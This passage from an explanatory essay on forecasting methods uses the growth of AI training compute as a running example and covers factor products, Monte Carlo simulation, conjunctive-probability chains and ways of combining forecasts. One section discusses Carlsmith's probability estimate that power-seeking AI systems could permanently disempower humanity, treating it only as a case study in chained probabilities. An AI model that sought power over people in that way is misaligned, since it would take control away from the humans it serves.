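If the share today is 1%, fivefold growth could continue through 2029 without reaching even the 10% limit. If it is 5%, growth would have to slow by early 2028. Growth could also continue longer if the stock grew faster. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as an older estimate has it, a 5% share would take 7.2 years to reach 100%. Lengthening runs from 100 days to nine months would multiply training compute by 2.7, a one-time gain that would let growth continue for about another year and a half.

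The same arithmetic applies to companies. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry, and continuing to quadruple their computing power would require investment to more than double every year.

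### How inside views fail

An estimated ceiling is reliable only if it accounts for the ways around it. Nesov pointed out that many leading models are now "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and may need as many as 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. That would cut the ceiling for 500 trillion tokens from 7.5 × 10²⁸ to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only six times Astra's compute. Developers can raise this ceiling 25-fold by repeating the same data about five times, with little loss. A forecaster who overlooked this would predict that growth was nearly over. Developers can also have models generate training data. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens for training its R1 model. The 2024 analysis discussed generated data but left it out of the estimate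 to be cautious.

Developers can overcome some limits by spending more. Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas power plants would add about 20% to the cost of a developer's chips, rising to 40% by 2030. A developer already spending tens of billions on chips is unlikely to stop because of that increase. Long delays are harder to shorten with money. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and power projects were waiting an average of five years to connect to the US grid. For a forecast that ends in 2029, the forecaster can assume that developers can pay for gas plants next to their data centers, and treat the long-distance grid as fixed.

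Forecasters set a ceiling too low when they miss workarounds or treat movable limits as fixed, and too high when they treat plans as outcomes. In 2024, projects totaling 1,480 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the US grid, more than the roughly 1,200 gigawatts of existing generating capacity, but companies withdraw most such projects. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities were trying to limit it to 300. OpenAI's figure for 2027 and Hyperion's for 2028 are also plans.

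Even a finished plan may not lead to the expected run. Nesov was right that systems of about this size would exist in 2026. But Nesov, like Dean, assumed that a developer would put much more of its computing power into a single run, and so forecast a run four times the size of Astra.

### An inside-view forecast

The table applies the method to the four factors chosen earlier. The changes in the last column are rough judgments for the three years to the end of 2029.

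| Factor | What drives it | What limits it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World computing stock | Investment and better chips | Packaging, memory, power and capital | 15-fold |
| Leading company's share | Revenue and outside funding | Rivals with money of their own | 1.7-fold |
| Portion of its chips in one run | Gains from larger runs | Experiments and customers | none |
| Training time | Larger runs on the same chips | Improving chips and algorithms | 1.2-fold |

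The stock would grow about 16-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The forecast uses 15-fold to allow for some slowing in 2029 as investment becomes harder to finance. The company's share rises from about 12% to 20%, a little more slowly than in Epoch AI's illustration. The portion stays the same for lack of evidence that it will rise or fall, and training time rises only slightly because it may already have leveled off.

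Multiplying the four factors gives about 30, or a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the 2024 assumptions about chip efficiency, but with 16-bit numbers, a run of that size lasting 120 days would draw about 3 gigawatts, less than the EPRI study expects for 2030. It would use about 2% of the world's chips if Astra used 1%. None of the ceilings rules out this run or one several times larger. The weakest input is the share of its chips that a company gives to one run. Doubling that share would raise the forecast to 60, and halving it would lower the forecast to 15.

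## Multiplying uncertain factors

The four factors from the inside view multiply to about 30. Each is uncertain, so the forecaster still needs an 80% range for the product. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, usually gives too wide a range, because the factors are unlikely to all be low or all be high.

### From factor ranges to a range for the answer

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and there is a simple rule for the uncertainty of a sum. If the errors are independent, so that knowing one would not help anyone guess the others, their variances add:

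variance of log(*A* × *B* × *C*) = variance of log *A* + variance of log *B* + variance of log *C*

If each logarithm roughly follows a bell curve, the half-width of its 80% range is always 1.28 standard deviations. The forecaster can therefore apply the rule to the half-widths by squaring them, adding the squares, and taking the square root of the sum.

Epoch AI's ranges for past growth show how this works. An error in a growth rate repeats every year, so over three years the half-width triples. For the number of chips, which had a yearly range of 1.50 to 1.91, the half-width in natural logarithms is

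3 × (ln 1.91 − ln 1.50) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.36

| Factor | Multiple after three years | 80% range | Half-width (natural log) | Half-width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4.8 | 3.4–7.0 | 0.36 | 0.131 |
| Speed per chip | 2.8 | 2.5–3.2 | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| Training time | 3.6 | 2.6–5.0 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| Product, independent errors | 48.5 | 29–81 | 0.51 | 0.258 |

The square root of 0.258 is 0.51, and *e* to the power 0.51 is 1.66. Dividing and multiplying the median of 48.5 by 1.66 gives the range of 29 to 81. If the three errors always moved together, the combined half-width would be the sum of the three half-widths, 0.82, and the range would be 21 to 110.

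The errors in the three factors look roughly independent in these data. Epoch AI fit the product of the factors directly and got an 80% range of 3.58 to 4.93 for yearly growth. On a natural-log scale, the half-width of that range is 0.16, compared with 0.17 for independent errors and 0.27 for errors that move together. This is a rough check, and the direct fit used a smaller set of models.

These ranges describe only the fit to past data, so they are too narrow for a forecast. The ends of the 29 to 81 range are a factor of 1.7 from the median, while Farmer and Lafond's method would put them a factor of five to eight away.

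### When errors are linked

Most real cases fall between independence and moving together. Correlation, written ρ, measures the link on a scale from −1 to 1. For two factors whose logarithms have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂,

variance of the sum = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂

With more factors, each pair adds a term like the last one. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of Epoch AI's factors would widen the range from 29–81 to 24–96. A negative correlation narrows the range. If developers with fixed budgets buy fewer chips when each chip is faster and more expensive, the errors in chip count and chip speed partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 between those two factors alone would narrow the range to 31–77.

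Forecasters rarely have enough data to measure these correlations, but they can look for shared causes. They can imagine learning that one factor was at the top of its range, and ask whether that would change their estimate of another. For the running question, it often would. If larger training runs keep producing better products, investors will pay for more chips, and the leading company will have a reason to use more of its own chips in one run.

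### A range for the inside view

The medians in this table come from the inside-view forecast, and the ranges are made up.

| Factor | Median change | 80% range | Distance from median to either end | Half-width squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World computing stock | 15 | 9.4–24 | factor of 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Leading company's share | 1.7 | 1.1–2.6 | factor of 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Portion of its chips in one run | 1 | 0.33–3 | factor of 3 | 1.21 |
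| Training time | 1.2 | 0.75–1.9 | factor of 1.6 | 0.22 |

The range for the world stock implies growth of about 2.1-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The share of chips used in one run has the widest range because it probably explains most of the fourfold errors by Dean and Nesov.

The squares add up to 1.81, so the half-width is 1.35 and each end of the range is a factor of 3.8 from the median. The median is about 31, so the 80% range is about 8 to 120. If the world stock, the company's share and the portion in one run are correlated at 0.5 with one another, the range widens to about 5.5 to 170 and the median stays the same.

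### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula works for products of factors whose logarithms follow bell curves. For anything more complicated, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values many times and counts the results:

1. Give each factor a probability distribution, for example one that matches its median and 80% range.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
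3. Multiply the values. One draw for the running question might be 18 × 1.2 × 2.8 × 1.1 ≈ 67.
4. Repeat thousands of times.
5. Sort the products. With 10,000 of them, the 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile.

To include correlation, the forecaster links the draws. The computer draws two independent numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It uses *z*₁ for one factor, and for the other it uses

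ρ*z*₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × *z*₂

Each factor's value is then its median times *e*^(*s* × *z*), where *s* is the standard deviation of its logarithm and *z* is the number drawn for it. A forecaster can instead simulate the shared cause by first drawing whether larger runs keep paying off, then drawing each factor from a range that fits that outcome. This takes more work, but an assumption about investors is easier to defend than a correlation of 0.5.

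Simulation is most useful when the formula contains something other than multiplication. Chip output, for instance, is limited by the scarcest input. Suppose that packaging and memory each have median growth of 15-fold over three years, with a range of 9.4 to 24 and independent errors. The chance that both grow more than 15-fold is only 25%, and the median growth for the scarcer one is about 12-fold. A forecaster who used only the two medians would expect chip output to grow 15-fold, which is too high.

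With 10,000 draws, the random error in an estimated probability of 10% is about 0.3 percentage points. That is far smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs, which more draws can't reduce.

### Why point estimates mislead

With the independent ranges above, the chance that the record will grow 100-fold is about 13%. Multiplying only the four medians gives 31, which might lead someone to conclude that it won't grow that much.

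A single number also hides the difference between the median and the mean. When a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve,

mean = median × *e*^(variance ÷ 2)

For the inside view, that gives a mean of about 53, well above the median of 31, because a few very large outcomes pull up the average. Someone budgeting for average power use needs the mean.

The gap can be enormous when the factors are very uncertain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Many published estimates are large, yet astronomers have found no other civilizations, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

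Sandberg and colleagues begin with a made-up case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it has none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

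The simulation's average is still 100, so the midpoints gave the right mean. But a few crowded galaxies produce much of that average, and the median expected number is only about nine. Several low factors in the same draw are enough to make life very rare.

Sandberg and colleagues did this for the real equation in two ways. They first drew each factor at random from the values that earlier researchers had published. The mean number of civilizations was 53 million, but in 30% of the draws the number was below one. They then used their own ranges, which gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of a number below one, so seeing no sign of other civilizations should not be very surprising.

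The result from their own ranges depends heavily on one input, the rate at which life begins. They gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, reasoning that scientists know very little about how life begins. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, that range alone gives a 41% chance of a number below one. Readers who think the range is far too wide can reject the 52%, but they would still need to give their own range. The main simulations also treat the factors as independent. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation, including life spreading between planets, and found modest effects.

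A bell curve on a log scale is a common choice for a product because, as the paper notes, the logarithm of the product tends toward a bell curve as the number of independent factors grows. This holds whatever the shape of each factor's distribution, provided no factor dominates. In the Drake equation, the origin-of-life factor dominates, and the result has a lump of high values and a very long tail of low ones.

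### Chains of yes-or-no conditions

For a chain of conditions, the forecaster multiplies probabilities instead of quantities. The correct rule for three conditions is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Ten conditions at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%. Few people can tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance by intuition, so an estimate that multiplies ten such factors can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

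Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that multiplying a chain of probabilities tends to give too low a result, and called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each one 50%, for a total chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

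Yudkowsky raises the familiar worry that forecasters ignore routes that aren't on the list and links between stages. He also argues that people avoid giving probabilities near 0 or 100%, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely.

A made-up model shows how much the links between stages can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 40%. The chance of passing any one stage, judged in advance, is 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). The chance of passing all six is

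0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%

instead of 2%. After four successes the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said about Trump. The stages are linked by a shared cause, just as the factors of a product can be.

Forecasters can know this and still adjust too little. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

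Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016) objected to Yudkowsky's general argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. A reply added to Yudkowsky's post defends the estimate on the grounds that its probabilities were already conditional and that it left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. Kaufman also wanted to see more examples of the method succeeding or failing before anyone called it a fallacy.

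One commenter thought that even careful conditioning would fail with about 30 steps. If freezing and storage went well, which was very unlikely by Kaufman's numbers, the best explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would change most of the later probabilities. Another reader complained that the name lets people dismiss a chain without finding a mistake in it. A former Good Judgment Project forecaster, quoted in the comments, recalled that its top forecasters used such chains all the time. This recollection and the Trump example are both only anecdotes.

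People may also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain, which would make their estimates too high. It suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why. In ordinary life, success at one stage often makes the next more likely, so a habit of not multiplying may work fairly well until someone meets a chain of independent events.

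### Ten conditions for transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the method to a long-range technology forecast. It defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Each probability in its list assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
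|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AI that matches a human worker costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
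| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the two conditions about computing more carefully than a simple chain of probabilities would. For the cost of running the AI, they combined two distributions, one for how much computation the AI would need and one for the future price of computation. They laid out the combinations in a grid and added up the probabilities of those under $25 an hour. A grid serves the same purpose as a Monte Carlo simulation when only two quantities are uncertain.

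They gave a 51% chance of enough silicon wafers and a 57% chance of enough electricity. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 29%. But an AI that needs fewer chips also needs less power, so they treated the two as linked and used 46%. That is close to the maximum of 51%, since the chance of meeting both conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the less likely one.

A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will be above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That method gives 1/2⁵, or 3%, but the true chance is 50%, because a high value in one quantity can make up for a low value in another. Likewise, in the running question, the chance that all four factors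 exceed their medians is 6% if they are independent, but the chance that their product exceeds 31 is 50%.

One of the two researchers replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. That answers the objection that they ignored links between the conditions, but it only partly answers the objection to fixed thresholds. A fixed threshold still excludes futures in which one factor falls short and another more than makes up for it, even if the forecaster conditions carefully. This objection is weaker for the cost condition, as the commenter acknowledged in a correction, because the grid lets better software make up for slower hardware.

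They also disagreed about how AI would learn. The commenter argued that developers could train thousands of copies in parallel, and that AI able to do research could speed up everything else, including robotics. The researcher replied that self-driving cars had needed millions of miles on real roads because simulations were imperfect, but was still open to a number higher than 40%.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but the conditions on cost and supply look easier to meet than they did in 2023. As the commenter quotes it, the cost condition required hardware and software together to improve cost efficiency about 100,000-fold. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, hardware will improve about 2,900-fold in 20 years. Software would then have to improve about 34-fold, or about 19% a year. Anthropic's advances using less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggest that software can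 improve faster than that, although they concern the cost of training AI rather than running it. The hardware trend also may not last 20 years.

The supply of AI chips has also grown quickly. The computing power sold each quarter rose about 60-fold between the start of 2023 and mid-2026, and wafers were not the scarce input. But AI that did nearly all valuable work would need far more chips and power, so this growth doesn't show whether the condition will be met.

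Raising the probabilities for cost and supply to 90% each would increase the final probability from 0.4% to 4.4%. For it to reach 50%, the probabilities of all ten conditions would have to average about 93%. Anyone who thinks transformative AI by 2043 is likely must either be very confident about each condition or think some are unnecessary.

### Checking a chain by rewriting it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results for its future. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

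65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith knew about the problems with such chains and tried to measure them. As one check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The shorter version drops the premise that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, so it also counts cases where people build them without strong incentives. Carlsmith also reversed the premises to estimate the probability that things go well, and got about 95%.

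The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose all the numbers and tried to keep them consistent. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and also warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. A better test would be to give the different versions to different people who had not seen the original.

Another check set every premise to its low value and then to its high value, which moved the answer from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith found that drawing the premises at random from their ranges narrowed this spread somewhat, but missed some of the correlations between them. The first method corresponds to the case of errors that move together, described at the start of this section, and the second to the case of independent errors. Carlsmith also treated 5% as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two, because the catastrophe could happen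 even if some premises were false.

### Listing more ways for something to happen

A forecaster can also split an event into alternative routes, any one of which would be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, argues that this creates the opposite bias. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2% chance, the event has an 18% chance. If the forecaster is reluctant to go as low as 2% and gives each route 10%, the estimate rises to 65%.

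Psychologists have found this effect in experiments. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people gave a higher total probability when they judged specific causes of death separately than when they judged the whole category at once. Describing an event in more detail doesn't make it more likely, but it may remind people of real possibilities they had overlooked, so the higher estimate isn't always worse.

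Routes to the same outcome can also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures more than once. For example, a forecaster might list a surge in investment, a merger between two developers, and a decision to put most of one company's chips into a single run as ways the record could grow more than 120-fold by 2029. But a surge in investment could help pay for the other two. For a quantity like this one, the forecaster can avoid double counting by including these possibilities in the factor ranges and using the simulation to estimate the chance of growth above 120-fold.

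## Combining the outside and inside views

For the running question, the outside view gives a median of 50 and the inside view gives about 30. There are several ways to merge two forecasts, and they often give similar medians but very different ranges.

### Correcting toward the class average

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a correction for experts who know how similar cases turned out and also have an opinion about the case at hand:

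forecast = class average + *r* × (case estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the outcomes. It is 0 if the estimates were worthless and 1 if they were perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. If *r* is 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

People tend to omit this correction. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of similar ones will probably predict sales in the top 5%, even while admitting that sales are hard to predict. If editors' impressions had nothing to do with sales, the best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

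A publisher with good records can calculate *r*. For a publisher without them, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could pick which of two books will sell more. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough *r*, so 80% gives 0.6. This shortcut probably pulls the forecast too far toward the average. If estimates and sales both follow bell curves, picking correctly 80% of the time implies an *r* of 0.81, which would raise the forecast to about 10,500.

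The value of *r* also determines the width of the forecast range, which equals the width for the whole reference class times √(1 − *r*²). An *r* of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, so an inside view has to be very good to justify a much narrower range than the reference class gives.

One objection is that corrected forecasts will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky reply that an imperfect forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many others as exceptional. They also warn that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. The procedure suits only estimates that the expert has not already moved toward the average. The inside view of training compute relies partly on past chip sales, so the full correction would move it too far toward the average.

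### Weighting by precision

Few forecasters have enough past forecasts to calculate *r*, but they usually have a range for each view. They can weight each view by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

Take a made-up case, measured in the base-10 logarithm of growth over three years. The outside view is 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the inside view is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The medians are therefore 79-fold and 25-fold growth. The precisions are 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4 and 1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11.1, so

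combined forecast = (4 × 1.9 + 11.1 × 1.4) ÷ 15.1 ≈ 1.53

combined standard deviation = √(1 ÷ 15.1) ≈ 0.26

The combined forecast is 34-fold growth, with less uncertainty than either view alone. Precision weighting is right when the two views are like unbiased measurements of the same quantity with independent errors.

Under those conditions, this combination is equivalent to Kahneman and Tversky's correction. The forecast moves 74% of the way from the outside view to the inside view. Their formula uses *r* as the weight because it applies to estimates that are as spread out as the outcomes. An estimate that equals the truth plus random error is more spread out, so its weight should be *r*². Here *r*² is 0.74, so *r* is 0.86, and the standard deviation is again 0.5 × √(1 − 0.74) = 0.26.

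An *r* of 0.86 would be impressive for a three-year technology forecast. Dean and Nesov both used inside views to forecast the largest run, and both were too high by a factor of about four, which is 0.6 on this scale, or twice the standard deviation assumed here. Precision weighting gives more weight to narrower ranges, whether or not they are justified, so an overconfident inside view gets too much weight.

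### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation changes if the two errors are correlated. With standard deviations *s*₁ for the outside view and *s*₂ for the inside view, the weight on the outside view should be

(*s*₂² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂) ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂)

If ρ is 0.5, the outside view's weight is (0.09 − 0.075) ÷ (0.25 + 0.09 − 0.15), or about 8%. The combined forecast is 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.30, almost the same as the inside view alone. If ρ is 0.6, the outside view gets no weight. Above 0.6, its weight is negative, which pushes the forecast below both views. Few people would trust that result, since it depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

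Outside and inside views of training compute are likely to have correlated errors. A forecaster could extend the trend in total compute as the outside view, then extend the trends in chip numbers, chip speed and training time and multiply them as the inside view. Both forecasts would use data on the same AI models in Epoch AI's database, so their agreement would be almost no extra evidence that either is right. A better inside view would still estimate growth in the world's chip stock partly by extending past sales, which helped produce the compute trend. A collapse in AI investment would make both forecasts too high.

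More forecasts help less than people expect when the errors are linked. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally accurate forecasts whose errors all correlate at ρ, the equivalent number is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of forecasts is worth more than two independent ones. This fits the earlier finding that averaging thirty answers from one language model barely reduced its error.

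Forecasters rarely know the correlation. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that weights that ignore correlations have usually worked better than weights that try to include them, because estimates of the correlations are so poor. But ignoring correlation when calculating the range is a mistake. In the made-up case, if a forecaster keeps the original weights of 26% and 74% and the true correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of the result is 0.31 instead of 0.26.

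### Mixing the distributions

A forecaster who thinks that one view is right, but doesn't know which, should use a mixture. In a simulation, the computer picks a view at random on each draw, then draws a value from that view's distribution. For an equal mixture, the variance is

average of the two variances + (gap between the means ÷ 2)²

In the made-up case, the variance is 0.17 + 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.48 around a mean of 1.65. The table compares the methods. Averaging percentiles means taking the midpoint, on the log scale, of the two 10th percentiles, then of the two medians, and so on.

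| Method | Mean (log₁₀) | Standard deviation | Median multiple | 80% range | Chance of more than 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view alone | 1.90 | 0.50 | 79 | 18–350 | 42% |
| Inside view alone | 1.40 | 0.30 | 25 | 10–61 | 2% |
| Precision weighting, independent errors | 1.53 | 0.26 | 34 | 16–73 | 3% |
| Precision weighting, correlation of 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.30 | 28 | 11–66 | 3% |
| Averaging percentiles | 1.65 | 0.40 | 45 | 14–145 | 19% |
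| Equal mixture | 1.65 | 0.48 | 39 | 12–210 | 22% |

The choice of method matters most for extreme outcomes. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a 100-fold increase would see a 3% chance under precision weighting and a 22% chance under the mixture.

The results differ because disagreement between the views widens the range only in a mixture. The formula for the precision-weighted standard deviation doesn't include the gap between the views, so two views that are far apart produce the same narrow range as two that agree.

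Wang and colleagues explain that mixing forecasts that are each well calibrated generally gives an underconfident result, with ranges that are too wide. But if the original forecasts are overconfident, as is common, a mixture may be better calibrated than either one. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review in which more than a quarter of true values typically fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure of. Some researchers prefer to average percentiles as a compromise.

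The weights in a mixture don't have to be equal. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report gave different weights to six estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI. Its median date was about 2055, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, recommends mixtures for combining reference classes with trends. In its example, past cases suggest 3–4 years between breakthroughs and a trend suggests 1.5–2, so the combined forecast might be 2–3 years with a wider range. Summarizing a mixture with one number can mislead, as this example shows. If the two ranges cover most of the possibilities, the period from two to three years is the gap between them and is unlikely under either view.

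Bayesian model averaging is a formal way to combine the two views. It weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to a single model, even if every model is wrong. The method is therefore poorly suited to forecasting growth in training compute, where both views are simplifications.

### Averaging probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster has two probabilities to combine. One option is to average them. Another is to convert them to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and take the geometric mean:

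combined odds = √(odds from view 1 × odds from view 2)

In the made-up case, the two views give a 42% and a 2.3% chance of more than 100-fold growth, or odds of 0.72 and 0.024. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.13, which is a probability of 12%, compared with 22% from a plain average of the probabilities. This method gives more influence to a forecaster who is nearly certain, which is useful if the certainty rests on good evidence, but a single careless forecast of 0% makes the combined probability 0%.

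Neither kind of average accounts for how much evidence the estimates share. Suppose two people start from even odds and each reaches 70%. If they used entirely separate evidence, their odds should multiply, giving odds of (7/3)², or a probability of about 84%. If they read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. Both averages give 70% in either case. Some forecasters therefore push averages toward 0% or 100%, though Wang and colleagues note that this is not always appropriate.

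### How well averaging works

Averaging has one guaranteed benefit. For forecasts *a* and *b* and an outcome *y*,

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *y*)² = ½(*a* − *y*)² + ½(*b* − *y*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

When the outside and inside views give different forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast is lower than the average of the two squared errors. For forecasts of 1.9 and 1.4, the difference is 0.0625 whatever the outcome. Averaging therefore has a lower expected squared error than picking one of the two forecasts at random, but it may not be more accurate than the better forecast.

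Simple averages of forecasts have often done well in large tests. Wang and colleagues describe a forecasting competition with 1,001 time series in which a simple average was more accurate than the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series, despite competing against much more sophisticated entries.

Elaborate weights often fail to beat equal ones. Researchers call this the "forecast combination puzzle", because weights based on past accuracy ought to do better. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best weighting schemes often adapt little or not at all to the data. The usual explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the weights, and when the best weights are close to equal, the estimation errors reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023)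 adds that two sets of weights must differ greatly to produce a meaningful difference in accuracy. In the made-up case, for example, equal weights give a standard deviation of 0.29 when errors are independent, compared with 0.26 for the best possible weights.

Recent work with language models is more favorable to learned weights. Peng, Luo and colleagues (*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026) took 70 AI forecasters that had answered questions about real events and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups. They set aside the best forecaster in each group and combined the others into 1,121 pairs.

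| Result, as a share of pairs | Plain average | Average of odds | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as both members | 66% | 61% | 96% |
| At least as accurate as the best forecaster in the group | 6% | 5% | 28% |

The learned weights in the table apply to the probabilities themselves. Peng and colleagues had at least about 500 training questions for each group, far more than anyone has for three-year forecasts of AI training runs. They also split the questions at random, so the training and test questions came from the same period. That probably made the weights look better than they would on later questions. For someone with two views and no track record, the 66% for a plain average is more useful.

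Combining more than two forecasters added little. At least one pair matched the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, and at least one combination of three did so in 12, but the number fell back to 11 with four or five forecasters. Another 2026 study they cite, by Aitchison and colleagues, found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes can be a better addition.

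### Which view to trust more

Tetlock advises starting from a base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case. The tournament evidence and the base-rate prompts give this advice some support, mostly for short-range questions.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends weighing several outside views by their relevance, then using an inside view to make any adjustments. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. But if the diner has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, none of those sources will predict the meal very well. The best political forecasters in Tetlock's earlier research also tended to draw on many models.

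The other position is to trust a well-understood mechanism even when it contradicts a long trend. Muehlhauser's example is the speed at which a processor carries out steps in sequence. This speed had risen for decades, so a forecaster using only that record would have expected it to keep rising. It stopped rising in 2004 because engineers could not reduce power use and heat fast enough.

When a commenter asked whether anyone had really predicted this, another searched the semiconductor industry's planning documents. The documents had warned of a possible limit around 2003–2005 and correctly identified its causes. But the commenter found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, and the industry's speed targets stayed far too high until 2007. Those were targets rather than forecasts, but they suggest that people can understand a limit and still plan as if the trend will continue.

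Much of this dispute is about how large *r* is for unfamiliar problems. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is low because new theories are easy to invent and hard to test, so forecasters should rely on ideas that have already worked elsewhere. Yudkowsky replies that the reference class also fails when the underlying causes have changed. He recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

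For training compute, how best to combine the outside and inside views depends on the factor. Engineers can calculate how many operations a chip can perform with a given amount of power, and they have tested those calculations many times, but nobody has a tested theory of how a company divides its chips between one large training run and everything else.

### Combining by factor or at the end

That difference is a reason to combine the outside and inside views for each factor before multiplying. Suppose the made-up case has two factors, chip supply and one developer's use of it, with the same totals as before.

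| Factor | Outside view | Inside view | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 1.11 ± 0.10 |
| Use of the chips | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.28 | 0.44 ± 0.21 |
| Total | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 1.55 ± 0.23 |

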